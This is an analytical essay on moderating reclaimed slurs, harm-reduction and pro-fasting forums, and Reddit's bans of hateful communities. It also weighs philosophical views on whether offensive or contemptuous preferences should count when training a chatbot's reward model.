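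Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge texts containing the f-word, the n-word or the b-word, slurs that some members of these communities have reclaimed. Six to nine people judged 100 texts for each word, drawn from X and older hate speech datasets. They marked whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and how the writer was using it. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

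The raters agreed very little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha averaged about 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The highest value for any single question was 0.33, on whether the b-word was derogatory.

Some of this disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a joke about women wanting a "lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven annotators also revealed differences that more context wouldn't resolve. For example, one trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men.

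A low alpha can suggest complete confusion even when annotators mostly agree, though. Alpha drops to around zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer and the exceptions are scattered. Something like this may have happened with the n-word texts, where alpha for reporting was −0.06 when annotators supposed that the author was not Black.

The author's assumed identity did change people's judgements. For the f-word and the n-word, annotators were less likely to want a text reported if they supposed that a member of the group had written it. They changed their minds most often about texts that used the slur with pride, and tended to treat derogatory texts the same way whoever the author was. (The sample was too small for these patterns to reach statistical significance.)

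Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, including attacks on people's identity. For each text, they measured the gap between Perspective's identity-attack score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the text.

| Slur | Average gap, author outside the group | Average gap, author in the group |
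|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| f-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| b-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Perspective scores only the text, so it gives the same score whoever wrote it. Its scores for the n-word never fell below 0.40, and they fit fairly well when the author is an outsider but badly when the author is Black. Perspective also gave a high score to a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the writer had used the British slang term for cigarettes. Yet its score for an insult that called someone the b-word and mocked their sporting record was 0.73 lower than the share of annotators who would report the insult if it came from an outsider.

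Chance and colleagues assume that Perspective's score is the probability that a person would want the text reported, so the gaps aren't exactly error rates. Even so, a difference in scale alone doesn't easily explain the n-word figures, because the same scores fit one kind of author three times as closely as the other.

A rule that treats a word as harmful in itself will misjudge much of what members of the group write. But a developer who asks "the community" to correct the rule will get conflicting answers, and a majority vote among six annotators would hide the disagreement. The annotators came from networks for people who work in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Chance and colleagues don't claim that these annotators represent anyone else, though a broader sample seems unlikely to agree more.

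### An exception that moderators miss

A platform's written policy can be right while its enforcement is wrong. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram forbid slurs but let people use them about themselves or in an empowering way. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes how this exception failed. (The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation, and its decisions on individual posts bind the company.)

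In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The aim, stated in the caption, was to reclaim the words. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. The post returned for good only after a Meta employee happened to notice the case and asked for a higher-level review. Meta could not explain the wrong decisions because its moderators don't record their reasons.

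The Board recommended translating the moderators' guidance from English into the Arabic dialects they use. Meta declined in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, saying that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that a single version keeps enforcement consistent. It did explain how it compiles its lists of slurs. Regional staff collect at least 50 examples of a word in use before Meta lists it, and teams review the lists every year. If a post lacks context and nothing else suggests an exception, Meta leans towards treating it as a violation.

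When information is missing, such a policy penalizes people who use the word harmlessly, much as a cautious cost model does with language that few labellers have assessed. The errors have continued. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more posts that Meta wrongly removed, only one of them in English. One of the five was a video from India about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta restored all five posts once the Board raised them.

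The Board chose these cases from appeals, so we can't use them to estimate how often Meta makes such mistakes. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish audit results that could be compared across languages, but Meta had not yet done so. Some mistakes have mundane causes. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, moderators judged an Argentine political poem, spread over several images, by the one image that contained slurs.

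A developer who writes an exception for reclaimed language into a model's policy should expect similar trouble. Hurried labellers may see the word and fail to apply the exception, and a cost model trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. The developer could check for this with separate test cases where the exception clearly applies.

### A word taken as proof of praise

Meta treated the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. The word is often translated as "martyr", but speakers also use it for victims of accidents, disasters and political violence, and in some Muslim communities it is a given name. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, it probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

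The dispute was over whether the word was good evidence that someone was praising terrorists. Nobody denied that such praise can do harm, and any harm it does falls largely on outsiders. Meta conceded that it was removing speech that posed no risk, particularly by Arabic speakers. It began reviewing the rule in 2020, could not settle on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in 2023.

In March 2024 the Board told Meta to end the blanket ban and to remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained at least one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, Meta should still allow news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

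Meta had suggested six signals, so it tested the shorter list of three on real posts from the markets where people use "shaheed" most. In July 2024, Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and the company agreed to adopt them in full. It gave no error rates and refused to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, criticised the response for vague wording and unclear thresholds.

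Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports an estimate by the Board's data team that the number of daily posts containing the word and receiving more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a lot of widely read speech, though news events could also have raised the figure. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the additional posts praised violence.

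The approach would suit a cost model, which could learn to look for separate evidence of the harm the rule is meant to prevent instead of treating the word itself as harmful. For reclaimed language, that evidence might be an insult aimed at a particular person. A developer could then measure, as Meta did, what content gets through when the word alone no longer counts as harmful.

### Fasting forums and drug advice

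In some communities, the people at risk are the members themselves. Online groups that promote eating disorders present starvation as an achievement and may swap tips for hiding it. Drug harm-reduction groups advise people who already take drugs, for example, not to use alone and to keep naloxone nearby to reverse opioid overdoses. Both kinds of group discuss dangerous behaviour in practical detail, so a rule against "facilitating self-harm or drug use" could easily apply to both.

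Advice on safer drug use and encouragement to fast for longer affect risk differently. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drug users who each have a 2% chance of an overdose in a year, we expect 20 overdoses. Advice that halves the chance prevents 10 of them. It would do more harm than good only if it also drew in more than 1,000 new users, each facing the reduced 1% risk. Encouragement to fast for longer has no such benefit, because it raises the danger for people already in the community and may attract others. Tips for concealment make things worse by keeping away the relatives and doctors who might step in.

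This comparison works better for individual messages than for whole communities. A member of a fasting forum may urge another to see a doctor about chest pains, and a member of a drug forum may boast about a huge dose. A cost model that learned to block the fasting forum's vocabulary and permit the drug forum's would get both messages wrong.

It is harder to establish whether removing the harmful messages improves members' health. People can often get around a filter. Chance and colleagues describe how users replace letters with asterisks or invent substitute words to keep their reclaimed language online, and someone sharing starvation tips could do the same. If they do, outsiders who could offer help will find the tips harder to recognise. Closing a community also takes away any support it gave.

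Online communities for fat people show why that support matters. For *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility*, Payne, Taylor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 fat people who had used such communities to cope with everyday mistreatment, including in healthcare. The paper also cites research in which participants in fat-acceptance blogs felt that their physical and mental health had improved. Someone who saw fatness only as a medical problem might class these communities as harmful to their members. Leaked TikTok guidelines, which Payne and colleagues recall, went further and called for suppressing "undesirable" users, including people who looked "chubby". Twelve interviews and self-reported benefits can't establish how such communities affect people's health overall, but they do suggest that policy-writers should ask what members gain before deciding that a community harms them.

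To test a rule of this kind, researchers would have to track outcomes such as hospital admissions, overdoses and whether people sought treatment. Counting forbidden posts is not enough, because the number could fall if members recovered, left or changed their spelling to avoid detection.

If a chatbot refuses to help someone who has already decided to take a drug, they may take it anyway, knowing less about the danger. Refusing to give fasting tips removes one source of encouragement, and the chatbot can still respond to the person's distress. A reward model that treats refusal as the safe answer to both requests does not account for this difference.

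### Reddit's bans of hateful forums

The best evidence on harm to outsiders comes from Reddit, where users create and run forums called subreddits. In 2015 Reddit banned several subreddits for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, whose members posted pictures of overweight people to ridicule them, and r/CoonTown, which published racist abuse of Black people.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, examined what the members did after the ban. They paired everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with a user who had never posted there but had used similar forums. The paired accounts were also similar in age, ratings from other users and number of posts. If members changed after the ban and their matches did not, the ban was the likely cause.

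| | r/fatpeoplehate members | Their matches | r/CoonTown members | Their matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21.15% | 10.49% | 19.33% | 15.69% |
| Deleted their accounts | 12.00% | 11.18% | 21.30% | 13.39% |

To measure hate speech, the researchers found the 100 words most distinctive of each forum and kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, members who stayed on Reddit used these words more than the users they were matched with. Afterwards the difference shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the full 100-word lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%.

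Former members also became more active in hundreds of other forums, but the bans did not significantly increase hate speech there. Replacement forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2 soon died out or were banned too. Other users deserve some of the credit. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, a 2018 study, found that former members surged into related forums, including the weight-loss forum r/loseit, but users and moderators there contained them. Its conclusion was that a ban needs strong moderation elsewhere to succeed.

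The drop of 80% or more overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the earlier figures include what members wrote inside the forums before the bans. Closing a hateful forum removes that speech even if nobody behaves differently anywhere else.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoid this problem in their own study of Reddit, which forbade hateful content in June 2020 and banned about 2,000 forums at once. They identified some 189,000 users of the larger banned forums and looked only at comments these people left in other forums. After the ban, these comments contained about 20% fewer slurs. The decline held when the researchers compared people within the same discussions, so users moving to politer discussions could not alone explain it. The most active members of the banned forums also commented about 10% more than before,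 which suggests the ban did not drive them off Reddit.

This is evidence against the idea that a hateful forum keeps its hatred contained. If it did, closing the forum should have left its members' language elsewhere unchanged or made it worse. It is puzzling, though, that slurs fell no further among people who had spent more of their time in the banned forums. Reddit also changed its site-wide rules on the same day, and people used to posting slurs had more reason than others to adapt. Some of the 20% fall may therefore come from the rule changes and not from the closures.

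### Where the members went

A ban can work for Reddit and still move the problem to another site. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, looked at Voat, a rival site, in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Interactions in the matching Voat communities rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for r/GreatAwakening, which Reddit banned in 2018.

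The study didn't track individuals, so it can't show how many of these people came from Reddit. How often people discussed moving between sites is also a poor guide to that number. In the r/fatpeoplehate community on Voat, the share of interactions that discussed moving fell from 3.81% to 0.56% after the ban, but their number rose from about 7 to about 260 because total activity grew so much.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels to websites of their own. According to Ahmed's summary, it found that participation declined but that some of the content may have become more extreme. Whether outsiders end up better off depends on both changes. If a move halves the number of posts but makes each one twice as harmful, outsiders are no better off, and no one has a reliable measure of how harmful each post is.

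These studies test whether a ban reduces hateful posts, not the underlying assumption that the posts injure the people they target. That assumption has support. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite research linking online hate speech to hate crimes, and Payne and colleagues' interviewees described harassment as a harm that came with taking part in online life. The case for calling r/fatpeoplehate harmful therefore doesn't depend on a majority disliking it, although the case against a reclaimed word may.

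### Site-wide rules, local rules and personal filters

Reddit sets limits for the whole site, and volunteer moderators add rules for their own forums. These rules can be very specific. The moderators of r/politics, for example, accept links only to news outlets on an approved list. Before 2020, Reddit generally left offensive forums alone unless they broke the law, called for violence or harassed people, so moderators made most decisions about taste and many about harm.

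Local rules let people with different norms share a site, and an automated classifier can undo that by applying one group's norms everywhere. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained toxicity classifiers on either men's or women's ratings of Wikipedia comments. Both kinds of classifier caught 46% or 47% of the comments that men rated as toxic, but only 42% or 43% of those that women rated as toxic. Training on women's ratings improved detection of what women found toxic by just one percentage point. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which may have made their ratings harder to learn.

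Binns and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be neutral between norms. Even where everyone now agrees, a classifier will apply today's norms to future speech. For example, a classifier trained before a word was reclaimed will keep labeling it an insult.

Some platforms go further than local rules and let each user set a toxicity threshold or list words they don't want to see. Chance and colleagues note that such filters can increase autonomy and, in some cases, well-being, but also shift the work of moderation onto individuals. A crude filter can make the same mistakes as a crude rule. In one study they cite, a participant objected to a switch that hides the n-word, because Black users who turned it on to avoid abuse would also lose friendly uses of the word.

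Personal filters work best when the harm comes from seeing the content. Someone who finds reclaimed slurs upsetting can hide them without silencing anyone. But a filter doesn't help someone who is mocked in a forum they never visit, and users who enjoy the mockery have no reason to turn it on.

### From a forum to a reward model

A moderator can usually see where a post appeared, who wrote it and how others responded. This context matters because a word that would be abuse on a stranger's page may be a greeting in a forum run by the group it refers to. A reward model often has only a prompt and an answer. The developer can supply some of the missing context by recording which service the model is running on, but a user can still copy a joke written for a private conversation and post it anywhere, including where the people it demeans will see it.

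This matters most for harm to people outside the community. Forums never fully contained that harm, and a chatbot's answers aren't confined to a community at all. A community's approval therefore does less to justify answer C, the demeaning joke, than it would on Reddit, where moderators and other users could at least see the joke and object.

The success of Reddit's bans doesn't transfer directly to chatbots either. When Reddit closed communities, their members ended up among people with different habits and active moderators. Removing an answer from a chatbot doesn't break up a community or put anyone under new moderators, so the studies give no reason to expect that users who can't get demeaning jokes from a chatbot will become politer elsewhere.

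Reclaimed language is difficult for a chatbot because it belongs to no community. Chance and colleagues' annotators were more tolerant of the n-word and the f-word when they supposed that a member of the group had written the text. If a chatbot uses the word in its own voice, some of them might judge it as they would an outsider. The worked example stipulates that B harms nobody, but a real developer would need to ask group members how they feel about a chatbot using the word itself. They may well accept a chatbot that translates a song containing the word, or keeps the word when editing a member's own post, and still not want the chatbot to use it when greeting them.

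Mistakes are also harder to correct in a chatbot. The owner of the Instagram account knew that Meta had removed the post and could appeal, though restoring it still took five reviews and some luck. A user whose chatbot has learned never to offer a reclaimed word sees only a bland answer and has no way of knowing there is anything to appeal.

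## Does a preference count if satisfying it harms others?

Suppose the developer has established that the minority sincerely prefers answer C and that C harms the third group it demeans. The developer must still decide whether the minority's enjoyment of C should count for anything when the reward model adds up people's preferences. Philosophers have long argued about this question, mostly with governments in mind.

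### Harm and offence

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic account of when society may interfere with someone. Society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own physical or moral good. Mill also thought that whether words are harmful can depend on the setting. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

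Under this principle, the majority's dislike of the reclaimed language in B doesn't justify suppressing it, because dislike isn't harm. Extreme fasting mainly endangers the person who fasts, so others may argue with an adult who does it but may not force them to stop. C may be restricted, and the corn dealer example suggests that the decision should depend on how the joke will be used. A user who wants to send it to a member of the third group is closer to the man addressing the mob than a user who wants it for a novel is.

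Mill left "harm" loosely defined. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it more precisely in a four-volume work on the criminal law in the 1980s. For Feinberg, one person harms another by setting back the other's interests in a way that also violates the other's rights. Beating a rival in a fair competition sets back the rival's interests but violates no rights, so it isn't harm by this definition. Offence is less serious than harm, and covers disgust, embarrassment and other unpleasant states of mind that someone wrongly causes. Feinberg allowed the law to restrict seriously offensive conduct, but only after weighing how intense and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the conduct's value to the person engaging in it.

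On this account, a majority user who stumbles on B suffers offence at most, and a setting that hides the word would prevent even that. Feinberg also accepted the old legal maxim that someone who consents isn't wronged, so helping an adult who freely chooses to fast does that adult no harm in the relevant sense. The choice may not be free, however, if an eating disorder has distorted the person's judgement. Mill likewise exempted children from his principle. C could cause harm or only offence. A stream of such jokes might encourage landlords to turn the third group's members away, which would harm them, while a single joke that one of them overhears might only offend. Research linking online hate speech to hate crimes makes harm from a stream of jokes a serious possibility, but it can't show what effect one joke has.

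Both philosophers were writing about coercion. A chatbot that declines to write a joke doesn't stop anyone from telling it, so a developer may refuse content on weaker grounds than a state would need to ban it. Neither principle determines how much weight a developer should give a rater's preference for C in training.

### Leaving some preferences out of the sum

On one version of utilitarianism, the best policy is the one that most fully satisfies people's preferences, weighted by strength. This seems to require counting a sadist's preferences along with everyone else's.

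John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He otherwise took people's own preferences as the final measure of what is good for them, once he had corrected for factual mistakes, careless reasoning and passing emotion. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In his view, this holds no matter how many sadists there are or how much they would enjoy hurting others. He still counted sadists as members of the moral community, but gave no weight to the hostile part of their personality.

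Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, held that pleasure in someone's suffering isn't bad in itself, and that sadism is bad because of the suffering it leads to. If Smart is right, the developer doesn't have to exclude sadistic preferences as long as the sum includes the victims' losses, which would require raters from the third group.

Harsanyi's rule also depends on motives, and a comparison doesn't show whether a rater picked C out of spite or for its clever wording. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposes a rule that ignores any concern for other people, whether kind or malicious, that doesn't affect one's own welfare. But a rater who enjoys C gains some welfare from it, so Ng's rule would seem to count that enjoyment.

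In a 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, which concern what I get, and external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose medicine is scarce and many healthy citizens are racists who want white patients to have it first. If officials count those wishes, black patients get less medicine because others think less of them, although they are just as ill. Friendly external preferences also distort the result. When people who never swim vote for a pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's wish in effect counts more than once. Dworkin concluded that utilitarians shouldn't count any external preferences.

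This applies to majorities as much as minorities. Dworkin's own example is a majority that wants to suppress homosexuality, which is a preference about how other people live. The majority raters' preference that minority users never see B, even in conversations the majority will never read, is also external.

To see what difference this makes, we can add some invented numbers to the worked example. Suppose only minority users will see the answer. They value A, B and C at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 as before, but 0.7 of the value they get from C comes from contempt for the third group. Each majority rater has no view on A but disapproves of B by 0.2 and of C by 0.3. The table adds up the preferences of all 100 raters.

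| Preferences left out | A: neutral | B: reclaimed language | C: demeans a third group | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −4 | A |
| The minority's contempt | 4 | 0 | −18 | A |
| The majority's disapproval | 4 | 16 | 20 | C |
| Both | 4 | 16 | 6 | B |

Harsanyi's rule gives the result in the second row if the majority's disapproval is moralistic but not malicious. C then loses by a wider margin, and B is no better off. Dworkin's rule gives the result in the last row, which allows B, the harmless speech, and blocks C, the harmful answer. A developer who applied Dworkin's rule only to the majority would end up selecting C.

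Compassion is also an external preference, which is awkward for Dworkin's rule. If majority raters mark C down because they feel for the people it demeans, the rule discards their ratings. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, raised a similar objection in a letter replying to the essay, arguing that the case for welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin could answer that such programmes rest on justice, or on the poor's own need for food. He defended preferential admissions for minorities partly by arguing that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. The third group would then have to be protected by a rule, or by its members' own wishes about how others treat them. In the third row of the table, five members who each lost 1 would be enough to put C behind B.

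The two kinds of preference are also hard to separate. A white student's wish for white classmates sounds personal, but Dworkin thought it usually depends on contempt. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he doubted that our vocabulary for motives is precise enough to separate such mixtures. His solution was a right to moral independence, which protects people from losing liberties merely because others think their way of life ignoble. If pornography caused violent crime, that would still be a legitimate reason to restrict it, because the reason doesn't depend on contempt and could apply equally to Shakespeare. Where people's objections mix taste with moral contempt, Dworkin would allow only restrictions that do no serious damage, such as confining pornography shops to certain districts.

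A default setting that hides reclaimed language until a user switches it on is roughly equivalent to the shopping district. But Dworkin objected to rules designed to embarrass, such as a ban on plain wrapping for pornography bought by post. Requiring users to declare their ethnicity before a chatbot will use reclaimed language could come close to such a rule, even if the developer only meant to prevent abuse.

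The underlying argument is about consistency. Utilitarianism appeals to us because it counts everyone's preferences equally. But if many people love a woman called Sarah and want her wishes to count double, counting that desire gives her wishes more weight than other people's. Similarly, counting a Nazi's wish that Jews have fewer of their preferences satisfied gives Jews less weight. Critics reply that a utilitarian can count the Nazi's disappointment as a fact without accepting the Nazi's theory. Dworkin answered that a theory built on equal weight can't also require us to help people who want to abolish it. I think that is convincing about Nazis, but few raters have a theory about whose preferences should count, and someone who laughs at C may just find it funny.

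### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering", and says it can be done with output filters or input filters. An output filter removes options, as constitutional rights and fixed limits on a chatbot's answers do. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the decision, as when a developer drops contemptuous ratings from the training data. Goodin prefers input filters, because a government that counts people's wish to humiliate a minority has already insulted that minority, even if a right then blocks the result.

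The two filters would also produce different models. A limit that blocks C still lets the taste for contempt affect how the reward model ranks everything else, including slightly milder jokes. Dropping contemptuous ratings removes that influence but doesn't guarantee that C loses, since other raters may like it for its wit. Goodin accepts that an output filter can be a useful backup.

Goodin looks for grounds for censoring preferences within people's own preferences, to avoid imposing the censor's values. A smoker who keeps trying to quit has shown a deeper preference than the one each cigarette suggests, and we could say the same of a person who keeps trying to stop fasting. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others give up theirs. Goodin finds grounds even in the sadist's preferences. Humiliating a person is satisfying only because society recognises that person's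 dignity, so the sadist has an interest in public policy that keeps recognising it.

That last argument is ingenious, but a sadist could want the law to respect people in general and still want exceptions. Goodin admits that internal grounds may not be enough. Some people are malevolent on principle, and a majority may never need anything from a small, permanent minority that would give it a reason to show restraint in return. If raters still endorse their contempt after reflecting on it, a developer has no deeper preference to appeal to and must rely on a moral judgement, as Kazeev and Phan openly do with their floor.

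### When a private choice conflicts with a unanimous one

Preferences about other people's lives cause trouble even when nobody is malicious and everybody agrees. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began from the thought that some choices belong to one person alone. As Sen puts it, society should let you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a nosy majority has views on the matter. He then asked for a way of ranking options that meets three conditions:

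1. It works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher (the weak Pareto principle).
3. At least two people each have some private choice between two options that their own preference settles.

Sen proved that no method meets all three. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two people he calls Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself.

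Prude would rather leave the book unread than read it, and that is Prude's own business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, and that is Lewd's own business, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both of them prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever option we choose, another ranks above it.

Raters express preferences like these whenever they judge what a chatbot should write for someone else. A developer therefore can't promise both to follow every preference that all the raters share and to always let each user control their own conversation.

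One proposed escape is to drop the first condition and consider only non-meddling preferences. If Prude and Lewd each care only about their own reading, Prude wants not to read the book, Lewd wants to read it, and giving it to Lewd satisfies both. This resembles Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences and has the same weakness, since real raters do meddle and someone must decide which of their preferences to ignore. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a version of the paradox also affects the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that his account can't easily use this kind of escape.

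### What a group may ask for

So far we have treated the private sphere as belonging to individuals, but a group reward model serves a community. In the 1990s, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that liberals should distinguish between the external protections and the internal restrictions a minority might want. External protections shield the group from the larger society's decisions, for example by securing its land or language. Internal restrictions limit the basic liberties of the group's own members, for example by punishing those who leave its religion. Kymlicka defended many external protections, where they make groups more equal, and rejected internal restrictions.

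Letting a minority's chatbot use a word the minority has reclaimed is an external protection, because it stops the majority from imposing its taste on how the minority speaks. A religious organisation that labels every account of abuse by its clergy as harmful is asking for an internal restriction. C is neither, because it doesn't protect the minority from anything.

The American political theorist Susan Moller Okin asked in 1997 whether multiculturalism is bad for women. She objected that Kymlicka's test covers mainly formal civil liberties, while much of communities' control over women happens at home, in matters such as marriage, housework and schooling. A group's spokespeople also tend to be its older men. Okin wanted younger women in particular to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

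A group reward model can reproduce this problem. If 14 of the 20 minority raters are men, and the men and women rank two answers about marriage in opposite orders, a model trained on their pooled ratings will learn the men's ranking. The group is no longer outvoted by the 80 majority raters, but its women are still outvoted within the group. Recruiting more women helps only if they feel able to disagree, which is one reason to collect ratings privately.

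Chandran Kukathas defended much wider toleration. He rejected special rights for groups, but held that people should be free to live by a shared conscience, even in an illiberal community, as long as members may leave. He worried that an authority strong enough to make every community treat its members justly could also impose its own mistakes. Okin's defenders can answer that the freedom to leave means little to a girl with no money, no schooling and no relatives outside the community.

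Leaving a chatbot is usually much easier than leaving a family. A developer could easily meet Kukathas's condition by letting any user switch quietly from the community's model to the general one. That protection fails if a parent or a school controls the account. Kukathas's case for toleration also mainly concerns how a community treats its own members, so it does little to help the minority defend C.

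### Claims in place of preferences

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common goals for AI alignment: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals give too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what the system does, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may have quite different values. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes, and expect these principles to be sensitive to context. The proposal fits Gabriel's earlier view that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept on reflection, which does not require identifying the true ones.

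Under this proposal, the third group has a claim even though it supplied no ratings. A developer who lets the model write C would have to justify that to the people C demeans. One who blocks B would have to justify that to the minority, and "other people dislike the word" is a poor justification. In the fasting example, the claims come mostly from the users, including those who might later wish the chatbot had refused.

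One simple way to weigh competing claims is to choose the answer whose largest individual complaint is smallest. Suppose again that only minority users see the answer. A minority user loses 0.8 by getting A instead of C, and 0.2 by getting B instead of C. If minority users get C, a member of the third group loses 1. This method therefore selects B, whether the minority has 20 members or 20 million. But if minority users valued C at more than 1.8, their complaint against B would exceed the third group's complaint against C, and the method would select C.

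So a claim can't just be a strong preference. A fair process would have to determine which preferences give people a claim, the problem Harsanyi and Dworkin were trying to solve. The outcome may also depend on who takes part, and a company that chose the participants would have much the same power as one that picked a jury.

### A joke that nobody else sees

These writers would agree about many cases. None of them thinks enjoying someone's suffering is enough to justify causing it, since even Smart would weigh the victim's loss. If a user wants C to threaten or harass somebody, they would all let the developer refuse. Most would also give little weight to the majority's wish that others avoid a harmless word in private.

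These views divide over a user who asks for C at home, laughs and tells nobody. No member of the third group loses a job or hears an insult. Mill's principle would leave this user alone, Feinberg would find little more than offence at the bare idea of the joke, and Dworkin would say that disgust at the user's character is no reason to interfere. Harsanyi gives the user's enjoyment no weight, so even a small risk that the joke will spread is reason enough to refuse. Goodin's worry about official approval of mean motives also favours refusal, if a company's product can insult people in the way a government can. Gabriel and Keeling's approach would require the company to justify itself to the third group, whose members might reasonably object to a machine that mocks them on request even if they never hear the jokes.

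Mill and Dworkin defended the freedom to read and speak, but that freedom doesn't give anyone a right to have a company write the joke. A developer can therefore accept their views on private life and still decline to produce C. The developer also has to set one policy for all users, including those who will post the joke.

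## Does deliberation change what people prefer?

A rater who picks the demeaning answer C might choose differently after hearing from the people it demeans. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and information before they judge, could therefore reduce the conflict between raters' preferences and safety norms before a developer trains a model on those preferences. It could also make the conflict worse, and researchers have found both effects.

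### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and put them in small mixed groups with trained moderators. The groups question experts from opposing sides. Participants don't have to agree, and at the end they answer the original survey again in confidence.

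*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend in 2019 when more than 500 registered American voters discussed five national issues. Unlike a control group, the participants moved closer together across party lines on many divisive proposals and came to dislike the other party less. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%.

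Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) found the opposite pattern in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each from a single city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group agreed with one another more than before, and the gap between the cities had grown. People gave their final views privately, so they weren't just going along with the group in public.

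The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this group polarisation. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, want the others to think well of them, and become more confident when the others agree.

Besides having a different mix of participants, the deliberative poll supplied balanced information and moderators and didn't ask groups for a joint verdict, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed. Still, a developer who gathered only the 20 minority raters to discuss C should expect their preference for it to grow stronger. Sunstein accepts that separate meetings can be valuable, because members of a low-status group may develop arguments there that they wouldn't raise in a mixed group. That is a reason to let minority raters discuss the reclaimed language in B among themselves before they meet the majority.

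### How decision rules affect dissenters

Including a minority in a group discussion doesn't guarantee that the others will listen to them. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve. Some juries had to reach a unanimous verdict, while others needed only ten or eight votes. Juries that needed unanimity deliberated for more than two hours on average, and those that needed eight votes for about 75 minutes. Under the majority rules, juries tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, and members of small factions spoke less.

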